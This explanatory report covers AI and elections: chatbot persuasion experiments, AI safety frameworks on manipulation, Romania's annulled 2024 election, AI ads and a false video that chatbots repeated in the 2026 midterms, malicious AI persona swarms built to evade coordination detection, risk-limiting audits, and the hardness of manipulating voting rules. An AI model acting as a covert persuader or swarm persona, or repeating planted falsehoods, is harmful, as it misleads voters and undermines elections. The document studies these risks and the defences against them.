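*Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that a campaign's chatbot may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse.

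Campaigns also want their supporters to act, and a chatbot's effect on opinions may be a poor predictor of its effect on actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, after talking to a chatbot. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, and instructing the chatbot to use facts produced the fewest. Most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

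If chatbots could raise turnout among supporters in the same way, the 2 in the formula for the margin would become a 1, because a supporter who would have stayed at home adds a vote without taking one from the rival. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition online, so the effect would probably be smaller. It is harder to establish whether online influence has changed the result of a real election, such as Romania's in 2024, than to establish any of these experimental effects.

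### Moving a poll instead of an election

Fading matters less to someone who wants to change a poll. If a government announced that it would poll the public on a policy in the first week of March, a campaign could hold its conversations in the last week of February, so that their effect would be near its peak during the poll. In the basic income experiment, the hidden effect was about three times as large among people who had raised a relevant subject within a day of the final survey. Those people differed from the rest in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

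The size of the effect also depends on the subject of the poll. A single conversation moved support for a basic income far more than it moved preferences between Harris and Trump. Governments and companies often want to poll the public about new or technical policies, on which few people have firm opinions.

Random sampling cannot correct for opinions that have really changed, but it forces an attacker to reach a large part of the public. If a conversation moves support by 21 points, the attacker would have to reach nearly 10% of adults, or about 25 million Americans, to raise the national figure by 2 points. A pollster could make this harder by keeping the poll's date secret or by repeating the question several months later.

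### Persuasion in developers' and regulators' safety rules

AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI included persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion the following year. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list, saying it would address the problem through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

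This decision is defensible in part, because OpenAI reserved the revised framework for severe harms that are sudden or irreversible, and the experiments suggest that persuasion is gradual and mostly fades. But an election result stands even after the opinions that produced it fade, and rules about use work only if they are enforced. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that 39 congressional candidates had disclosed paying for an OpenAI subscription. The payments do not prove that anyone broke the rules, since a campaign can also use ChatGPT to plan a schedule. The models themselves rarely refuse requests for political persuasion, and in Chen and colleagues' first experiment every chatbot argued the side it was given.

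Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It does not specify how many points on an opinion scale would count as a substantial change. A number from a laboratory would be hard to interpret, since the researchers in the basic income study measured effects of both 1 and 21 percentage points on the same question.

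The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. The other three are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of human control. Signing is voluntary, but it lets companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk that it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier.

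Rules for the most advanced models may not cover some of the most persuasive ones. As adopted, the AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training Llama-3.1-8B took about 7.5 × 10²³, roughly a thirteenth of the threshold, yet their reward model made it as persuasive as a leading commercial model from the previous year.

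Velez and colleagues recommend that outsiders regularly ask popular chatbots the same questions and check the answers for political changes. A hidden bias has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so these audits could catch a company that tried to influence all its users. They would be less useful against a campaign's text messages, which only the campaign and the people it contacts can see.

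## Romania in 2024 and the United States in 2026: manipulation in real elections

In an experiment, researchers can compare people who talked to a chatbot with people who did not. Real elections rarely allow this comparison because nobody randomly assigns who sees which part of a campaign. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court had to rule on whether covert campaigning on TikTok had spoiled a presidential election, and it had no measurement of how many votes the campaigning had changed.

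### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round with 22.9% of the vote. He had campaigned mainly on TikTok and declared that he had spent nothing. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right mayor, also reached the runoff, with 19.2%, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified reports from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had promoted Georgescu and become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of these accounts were created in 2016 and had done little before those two weeks. According to the reports, one TikTok user had also paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu.

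On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff, the court annulled the whole election. It cited undeclared campaign funding and the covert use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. Election authorities later barred Georgescu from the rerun, held in May 2025. George Simion, another nationalist, won the first round with 41% but lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, who took 53.6%.

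The interior ministry had likened one influencer campaign to an earlier Russian operation in Ukraine, but the Romanian investigative site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for it. The party had ordered videos that described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, but the campaign ended up promoting Georgescu. The party denied having meant to help him.

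There is other evidence of covert support. TikTok said it had removed a network of more than 27,000 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and a nationalist party. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order and said that a Russian online campaign had benefited him. Georgescu denies wrongdoing.

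The published evidence suggests that AI played a small part in the manipulation. People were buying followers, paying influencers and coordinating accounts well before language models could write a convincing post. But TikTok's recommendation system is a form of AI, and fake likes and comments can lead such a system to show a video to more people. The court's reference to artificial intelligence is easier to defend if it means this kind of system than if it means deepfakes or chatbots.

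### Votes that nobody could measure

Georgescu received about 2.12 million votes, roughly 351,000 more than Ciolacu in third place. To put Georgescu in the runoff, the covert campaign had to win over about 351,000 people if they would otherwise have stayed at home or backed minor candidates. If they would otherwise have split almost evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu, about 233,000 would have been enough, because each vote Georgescu lost would have gone to a rival. The campaign therefore had to account for between 11% and 17% of his votes.

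Nobody knows whether it did. TikTok shows people videos it predicts they will like, so those who saw Georgescu most often were probably already more inclined to support him. The polls are a poor baseline, since they may have missed supporters he had before the accounts became active. Simion's 41% in the rerun suggests that many Romanians wanted a nationalist president whatever happened on TikTok, but some of his voters may have been angry about the annulment.

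A far smaller effect could have changed who faced Georgescu in the runoff. If the campaign took 2,741 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it decided second place. That is about 0.03% of all votes, too small for any poll to detect.

The court could establish that someone had broken campaign rules, but it could not determine what the result would have been without the violations. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, responded in January 2025 with a report on when courts may cancel elections. It recommended annulment only when violations may have affected the outcome, and said that courts should not rely solely on classified intelligence. It also acknowledged that violations in online campaigning are hard to prove.

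A court that waits for proof that manipulation changed the outcome may let a manipulated result stand, because that proof will probably never arrive. But if courts annul elections on evidence of manipulation alone, a side that expects to lose could buy conspicuously fake accounts that support the likely winner and then ask for an annulment. There is no sign that anyone did this in Romania, but the Liberals' campaign shows that one party's money can end up promoting another party's rival.

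### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The best figures on AI in American campaign advertising come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads. Its first count, in May, found $19.7 million in spending on AI ads (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By early September, it had found 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, and sponsors had spent just under $80 million showing them (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). The October count was 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a total of $187 million and reported that Republican-affiliated groups were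 behind 90% of the ads.

These increases are large, but they started from almost nothing. Total ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the known AI ads made up less than 3% of it.

The true share is higher. The Wesleyan Media Project, which finds AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and its staff's observations, calls its total an undercount. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and 69% of the ads it had found by September carried none. The project probably notices an AI-made clip of a candidate saying something absurd more often than an AI-made background in an otherwise ordinary ad. The count may also have grown partly because more people are looking for such ads.

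Some of the ads were plainly caricature, such as one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Others were closer to impersonation. PolitiFact describes six ads by the group Citizens for Sanity in which a lifelike James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, seems to say that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist".

Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, calls Talarico one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year and reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology. But a lost election is weak evidence that an ad failed, because groups tend to spend most against the opponents who worry them, and the ads may have narrowed some defeats.

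A better reason to expect modest effects is that AI makes ads cheaper to produce but not to show, and the $187 million went on showing them. AI-made ads are also still ads, which usually move voters by less than a percentage point. They could do more harm if viewers mistake invented scenes for real ones or stop believing real recordings. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford's programme on law and AI, says that the American public increasingly doubts what leading institutions present as fact, and that AI makes this worse.

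No study published by early December appears to compare the votes of people who saw these ads with those of similar people who did not. A campaign could make this comparison possible by randomly choosing which areas receive an ad. Without it, researchers can report how much sponsors spent and how many people watched, but not how many votes the ads changed.

### A false video that chatbots repeated

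On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on the social network X posted a video that falsely accused Talarico of sexual abuse. More than 850,000 people watched it within a day, before X suspended the account. The video was probably AI-generated. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had made a similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate.

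By the next morning, three AI services were repeating the claim when asked about it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard got the claim from Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results. The sources AI Overview cited did not mention the accusation.

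The services were vulnerable because the story was new. For the first few hours, the only pages about an invented event are those that spread it, and a system that answers from whatever it finds will repeat their claims. Researchers call this lack of other sources a data void. Search engines have the same problem, but a list of links shows the reader where a claim comes from, while a chatbot can restate a post from an unknown account as fact.

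It is unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to reach the chatbots. It is also unclear how many people saw the false answers, since NewsGuard asked the questions itself. The number could be small, because people would usually ask about the accusation only if they had already heard it.

Private companies did most of the work of exposing the video. A week earlier, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) had reported that the federal government was withdrawing from this kind of work, based on accounts of weaker cooperation with states and industry.

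### Campaigning for the AI vote

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults, about 21 million people, said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Far more people see AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported by Xinhua, about 40% of voters had received election details through an AI search summary, though only 1% considered AI their most credible source. The surveys asked different questions of different groups, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that search summaries matter more than chatbots.

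Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined two collections of chatbot queries and classed between 5% and 18% of them as political. Users asked for facts, such as when the election was, much more often than for judgements, such as whom to vote for. Kevin Greene of Princeton tested chatbots and AI search summaries on how, when and where to vote. For most kinds of answer, between 92% and 95% were accurate, though accuracy was lower in Spanish.

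If each of the 21 million asked one such question, an error rate of 5% to 8% would mean more than a million wrong answers. But random errors would do little to favour one candidate. Someone trying to manipulate an election needs errors that consistently help the same side, and several organisations now study how to influence the answers.

Run for Something, a progressive group, launched CampSight, a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has published research on which sources the models cite most. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic.

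Much of this is ordinary publicity. When a candidate posts a clear account of her record where chatbots will find it, their answers become more accurate. The same methods work for false material. Wedgewood's invented polls reached chatbot users through polling sites, apparently without anyone planning it. A campaign that knows which three or four sites a model relies on for a local race can concentrate on those. It can check its progress by asking the chatbot the same question every day, which is much faster and cheaper than polling voters.

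### Coordinated AI personas

The Romanian accounts were noticeable partly because so many became active together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of operation that would avoid this. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they say, and adapt as people respond. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

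Platforms usually detect coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence. Suppose two people each post once a day at a random minute. The chance that they choose the same minute three days in a row is 1 in 1,440³, or about one in 3 billion. Among 25,000 unconnected accounts there are about 312 million pairs, so a platform would expect to find such a match in about one of every ten searches. Finding hundreds would be strong evidence of a single operator. A swarm that posts at irregular times and writes every message afresh removes this evidence, because its accounts then mainly share the opinion they promote, which genuine supporters also share.

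Parts of such a system already exist. Schroeder and colleagues cite deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory studies in which language models changed people's firmly held beliefs. They also describe Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models.

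Schroeder and colleagues predict a complete swarm, in which one operator could run thousands of personas, place them in many communities and make a fringe opinion look like the common view. People often adjust their opinions to what others seem to think, so this could persuade them without any good argument. The personas might also harass candidates until they withdraw, or spread doubts about election officials until voters accept a postponed election. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms are designed and run, and that some users may move to smaller groups or trusted news outlets instead. They report no case of a swarm changing an election.

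They also expect swarms to improve themselves by testing millions of variations of a message and keeping those that work. This could make swarms very good at attracting likes and replies, which arrive within minutes, but not necessarily at winning votes, which are secret. The message that gets the most replies may be the one that most annoys people who would never have agreed with it. The operator would have much the same difficulty as the Romanian court in telling whether the messages changed votes, and private polling could only partly overcome it.

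Schroeder and colleagues recommend constantly monitoring for suspicious coordination, testing detectors on simulated swarms, and setting up an international network of researchers to share evidence. They also favour proof of personhood, but warn that criminals can hijack verified accounts and that many people lack identity documents. They say they aim to make attacks more expensive, since they expect attackers to keep adapting.

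### The record of past alarms

Several widely feared technologies have had little visible effect on elections. After 2016, many people believed the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had helped elect Donald Trump by using psychological profiles of Facebook users. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used common methods, and that some of its own staff doubted its claims. Russian accounts on Twitter also caused alarm, but a study that Schroeder and colleagues cite found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to those accounts' posts. The study detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

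The next alarm concerned generative AI in 2024. In January, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice, and federal regulators banned such calls within days. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns, but concludes that AI did not define the campaign. VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's elections in Europe. In Indonesia, a party used an AI likeness of the dead dictator Suharto to endorse its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, whom the party also supported, won the presidency, but he had led the polls comfortably for months. A researcher interviewed by NPR (2024) saw a different kind of damage, a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" that led some people to stop trying to work out what was true.

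This record is good evidence against very large effects but poor evidence against small ones. If deepfakes had moved 10% of voters in 2024, analysts would almost certainly have noticed the gap between the polls and the results. But polls taken just before an election miss a candidate's support by nearly 2 points on average, so an effect of a few tenths of a point would be indistinguishable from ordinary polling error, even though it could decide a close race.

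Whether stronger AI would have larger effects depends on why the effects so far were small. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that the supply of false material was never the main limit. The internet already holds more of it than anyone can read, and most people see little of it because they pay little attention to politics or prefer familiar news sources. If they are right, most of what a stronger system writes will go unread, even if it writes better or a thousand times as much. VICE's explanation is instead that AI propaganda was still too poor to work. If so, better models should change the result.

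The experiments with chatbots offer some support for each explanation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion in an ordinary assistant had little effect because the subject seldom came up, which fits the first. Newer models persuaded people more when people agreed to talk to them, which fits the second. AI personas would test both, since they are supposed to win attention by spending months in groups where people already read one another's posts. Nobody has published a measurement of whether they can win attention this way.

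The Social Science Research Council noted that campaigns had been cautious with generative AI in 2024 and warned that this might not last. Spending on AI ads in 2026 supports that warning. Elections in which campaigns barely used AI provide little evidence of its effects when they use it heavily. The 2026 midterms will be more informative once researchers can match voters' exposure to AI material with records of whether they voted and surveys of whom they chose.

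### Checking the count with a risk-limiting audit

Counting is much easier to protect than opinion, provided that there is a paper record of every vote. A risk-limiting audit is a check of randomly chosen paper ballots that has a known maximum chance of confirming the wrong winner. Colorado ran the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017. One common method comes from *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012). For a race between two candidates, it works as follows:

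1. Officials count the ballots by machine, announce the result and store the paper in numbered batches, with a list of how many ballots each batch contains.
2. They choose a risk limit a, the largest acceptable chance of confirming a wrong winner. Here it is 5%.
3. They roll dice in public to get a random number, and a published program uses that number to choose ballots from the list.
4. Staff fetch each chosen ballot, read it by eye and update a score that starts at 1. If the announced winner has a share s of the vote, a ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 2s and a ballot for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − s).
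5. If the score reaches 1/a, which is 20 here, the audit confirms the result. Otherwise staff keep drawing ballots, if necessary until they have counted every one by hand, and the hand count then decides the winner.

Suppose the winner is ahead by 5 points, 52.5% to 47.5%. Each ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 1.05 and each ballot for the loser by 0.95. If the announced result is correct, slightly more than half of the ballots push the score up, and its logarithm grows by about m²/2 per ballot on average, where m is the margin written as a fraction. The score must grow from 1 to 1/a, so

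ballots needed ≈ 2 × ln(1/a) / m²

With a = 0.05 and m = 0.05, this is 2 × 3.00 / 0.0025, or about 2,400 ballots. The more exact formula in *BRAVO* gives about 2,415. Both figures are averages, so a particular audit may need more or fewer.

| Winner's margin | Ballots needed at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 |
| 10 points | 600 |
| 5 points | 2,400 |
| 1 point | 60,000 |
| 0.5 points | 240,000 |

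The number of ballots an audit must sample hardly depends on the size of the electorate, unless the electorate is small. A poll of 1,500 people can describe a large country for the same reason. But an audit avoids the worst problems of polling, because officials have a complete list of ballots and can examine every ballot they draw, whereas Pew's polls have a response rate of 3%.

If the announced winner actually tied, ballots for either candidate are equally likely, so each draw multiplies the score by 1.05 or 0.95 with equal chance, and the average multiplier is exactly 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise they would end up with more than $1 on average. If the announced winner actually lost, that chance is even smaller. The chance of confirming a wrong winner is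 therefore at most 5%.

This argument holds however the totals came to be wrong. Even if an AI system had rewritten the software in every counting machine and hidden the change from every test, the paper would still show how people voted, and officials roll the dice after they have announced the totals. To do better than 5%, the attacker would have to predict or control the dice, or change the paper. This limit stays the same as AI agents improve, whereas tests for telling them from people become less reliable.

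The narrower the margin, the more ballots the audit has to check. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a percentage point. Under the formula, an audit of that result would check roughly a million ballots, but the state hand-counted all 5 million. The count found several thousand ballots that four counties had left out, too few to change the winner. In Romania, the gap between Lasconi and Ciolacu was so small that the number of ballots required by the formula exceeds the number the two candidates received, so only a full recount could settle second place.

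Officials can check close races with far fewer ballots if the counting machines record how they read each ballot. Staff then compare each chosen ballot with the machine's record of it. If they find no discrepancies, this comparison audit needs about 130 ballots for a 5-point margin and about 660 for a 1-point margin.

An attacker who cannot defeat an audit's sampling can try to alter the paper ballots instead. Some voters use a touchscreen that prints their ballot, and a hacked machine could print the wrong choice. Bernhard and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, tested whether voters would notice, using machines that changed one vote on each printout. Without special prompting, only 40% of participants looked over the printed ballot, and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. An audit would treat every unnoticed change as a genuine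 vote. Hand-marked ballots avoid this problem, but officials must still guard the storeroom, check the list of batches and make sure only eligible people voted.

An audit also has to convince people who do not want to believe the result. Georgia's hand count confirmed Biden's victory, but Donald Trump kept saying he had won the state. The federal government used to help local officials answer false claims about elections. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice says that the government has cut much of this support and now spreads false claims itself. He adds that many local officials would no longer accept its help if it were offered.

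## Voting rules that rely on manipulation being hard to compute

A risk-limiting audit can confirm that officials counted the ballots correctly, but not that voters marked them honestly. With three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes get a better result by ranking them dishonestly, and no reasonable voting rule completely prevents this. In the late 1980s, three researchers proposed defending against it by choosing a rule under which a computer would take far too long to work out which false ranking would help the voter.

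### When a false ranking pays

Under the Borda count with three candidates, each ballot gives 2 points to the first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the last. Suppose three voters prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to C to A.

| Ballots | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| One of A's supporters ranks A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Two of A's supporters rank A, C, B | 6 | 5 | 4 |

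B wins if everyone votes honestly. Two of A's supporters can make A win by falsely ranking B last. One of them can do it alone if ties go to the candidate who comes first in alphabetical order.

The trick can also backfire. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010), a survey of this research, gives the example of an election between two popular options, with 104 and 98 supporters, and a third with only 7. If everyone votes honestly, the popular options get 307 and 306 points and the third gets 14. If both large camps rank their main rival last, the third option wins with 216 points.

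In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a very wide class of voting rules has this weakness. Their theorem applies when

- voters rank the candidates and the rule picks one winner from the rankings, without using chance;
- voters may hold any ranking;
- at least three candidates could each win under some set of ballots;
- no voter is a dictator, whose first choice always wins.

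Under these conditions, there is at least one set of ballots in which some voter would get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

The theorem does not cover a majority vote between two candidates, where voting for the candidate you prefer can never hurt you. It also does not cover rules that use chance. If officials draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, voters have no reason to lie, but the winner might be someone almost nobody wants.

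Some questions also limit which preferences people are likely to have. Suppose five people want tax rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own figure. If the rate is set at the average of their answers, it is 38%, and the person who wants 40% can get it by answering 50%. If the rate is set at the median (the middle answer), it is 30% and nobody gains by exaggerating. People who rate an AI system's answers for training can also exaggerate to shift the result if the developer averages their scores.

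The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns genuine voters who misreport their preferences. Using the median to decide the result does not stop an attacker from adding fake people, and an honest ballot may still reflect a chatbot's false claims. Gibbard and Satterthwaite also did not show how often a false ranking helps a voter or how hard it is to find one that does.

### The proposed defence

In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick accepted that manipulation would always be possible and studied how long it would take to work out how to do it. They assumed that the manipulator already knows every other ballot. With five candidates, the manipulator can try all 120 rankings. With 20 candidates there are 2.4 quintillion rankings, and a computer testing a billion a second would need 77 years to try them all.

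For many rules, however, they found a shortcut:

1. Put the candidate you want to win in first place.
2. For the next place, look for a candidate who could take it without overtaking yours.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If at some point no remaining candidate fits, no ballot will make yours win.

In the Borda example, one of A's supporters would put A first and then try B second. That would give B 7 points against A's 6, so the voter would put C second and B last, which produces the tie in the table. With 20 candidates, the procedure takes at most a few hundred checks. It works for the Borda count, elections in which each voter names one candidate, and several other rules.

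A manipulator cannot safely fill in the ballot one place at a time under a rule that chess federations use, with small variations, to break ties. Each candidate's main score is the number of head-to-head contests won minus the number lost. If candidates tie, the winner is the one whose beaten opponents have the highest total score. Ranking a candidate higher can therefore also help every rival who has beaten that candidate.

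Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful ballot under this rule is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". One such question is whether any ballot would make your candidate win, because a computer can add a proposed ballot to the others and count. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a quick way of solving it would also give a quick way of solving every problem in NP, including many in scheduling, packing and logic that people have studied for decades without finding a quick method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

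Bartholdi and colleagues' proof turns a logic puzzle into an election. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three statements, and the task is to choose which statements are true so that every clause contains at least one true statement. Other researchers had already shown that this puzzle is NP-hard. In the election, your candidate has one rival for each clause. All the rivals tie with your candidate on the main score and are 3 points behind on the tie-break. Each rival has beaten three minor candidates, who correspond to the three statements in its clause. Every minor candidate has one undecided contest, against the candidate for the opposite statement, and your ballot will settle it.

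A rival catches up with your candidate only if all three of those minor candidates win, so your candidate wins outright if, for every rival, at least one of the three loses. If a minor candidate's loss stands for a true statement, this is the same as every clause containing a true statement. Anyone who could quickly find the winning ballot could therefore quickly solve the puzzle.

Bartholdi and James Orlin extended the idea in 1991 to the single transferable vote, which Ireland uses to elect its parliament. In its simplest form, with one winner, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices, and repeat. One ballot can change which candidate they eliminate first, and therefore which votes transfer in every later round.

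### Why hardness gives little protection

Manipulating a voting rule can be NP-hard even if only a few contrived cases are difficult and a computer can solve all the others quickly. Walsh raises this objection in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010) and suggests measuring the difficulty by experiment. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), Walsh took votes from real elections and several random models and used a computer to search for a false ballot that would help one voter. In almost every election, the computer easily found one or proved that none existed.

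The Borda count gave a similar result. One manipulator can use the shortcut, but *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) proved that the problem is NP-hard for two manipulators working together. It also presented programs that found the best possible manipulation in almost all of the random elections tested.

Most elections also have too few candidates for the defence to matter. Faliszewski and Procaccia point out that when there are few candidates, a group of manipulators can try every combination of ballots. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, so ten manipulators have only 3,003 combinations to check.

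These findings leave open whether some other rule might be hard to manipulate in most elections. In 2008, Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan showed that this is unlikely for elections with three candidates. They assumed that every ranking is equally likely for every voter and that the rule treats all candidates alike. They proved that a random false ballot then has a reasonable chance of helping the voter who casts it, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship. A manipulator could therefore test random ballots on a computer until one worked.

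Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended this line of work to any number of candidates and to rules that favour some of them. They proved that the chance of a random set of votes being open to manipulation shrinks no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of the numbers of voters and candidates. The chance can still be very small. For example, a chance of one in n³, where n is the number of voters, would be consistent with their result, and with a thousand voters it is one in a billion.

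The size of a manipulating group usually matters more than its computing power. In an election with n voters who vote at random, the leading candidates tend to finish about √n votes apart. According to Faliszewski and Procaccia, a group much larger than √n can almost always change the result under a wide range of rules, and a much smaller group almost never can. For a million voters, √n is 1,000. Real electorates are less evenly balanced, and a win by half a percentage point among a million voters is a lead of 5,000 votes. A big enough group can use a very simple plan, such as ranking its candidate first and spreading the lower places evenly among the others. Manipulation is hard to compute mainly for groups close to the threshold size.

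In defense of the complexity approach, *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) fairly objects that results about how often manipulation is easy depend on particular assumptions about how people vote. People who like one left-wing candidate tend to like the others too, so real votes are not random. Faliszewski and Procaccia likewise concluded that it was still an open question whether any reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate, although all the work up to then suggested that none is.

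That does not make NP-hardness an adequate safeguard. An election authority needs to know that the election it is about to hold will be hard to manipulate, and worst-case proofs cannot show that. Most voters would never do the calculations. Faliszewski and Procaccia were more worried about software agents, which have "all the patience and computing power necessary" to analyse an election and feel no duty to vote honestly.

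### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A defence based on hardness also depends on nobody finding a faster method. In October 2026, AI systems disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about the hardness of 3-SAT, a logic puzzle very similar to the one in Bartholdi and colleagues' proof. With n statements, trying every combination of true and false takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero, so each additional statement would multiply the work by a constant factor.

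OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its method on 16 October with no human input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's method:

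steps ≈ 2^(constant × n × log log n / √log n)

The improvement appears extremely slowly. If the constant is 1 and logarithms are base 2, the exponent for a million statements is still about 97% of n.

Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to prove lower bounds on the time needed to solve certain problems. Those proofs no longer support their conclusions, though Fortnow points out that the conclusions may still be true. In *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time* (2018), Knop, Koutecký and Mnich described a method for finding the cheapest set of voters to bribe. Its running time grows only with the cube or fourth power of the size of the election under most of the rules they studied, but extremely fast with the number of candidates. They hoped that someone would use the hypothesis to show how much of that time is unavoidable, but such a proof would now need a different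 assumption.

The refutation does not affect NP-hardness, which depends on P ≠ NP. That question is still open, and the new methods are far too slow to settle it. They also do not speed up every problem in NP, because translating another problem into 3-SAT can greatly increase the number of statements. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new methods will never beat the programs people already use to solve 3-SAT puzzles. Someone trying to manipulate an election gains almost nothing from them, since Walsh's experiments had already shown that existing programs were fast enough.

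The refutation is more useful as a warning about the support for such conjectures. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, gives several reasons for believing P ≠ NP. One is that many people have looked for a quick method and failed, though he says this is "not mathematical evidence". Before the refutation, people had also failed to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis for more than 25 years. The 5% limit of a risk-limiting audit does not depend on any such conjecture.

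### Districts drawn by computer

The people who run an election can change its result more easily than any voter can. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) applied the complexity defence to this kind of control in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* and found that some voting rules resist it while others are vulnerable. In the United States, the best-known way to control an election is to draw district boundaries that favour one party.

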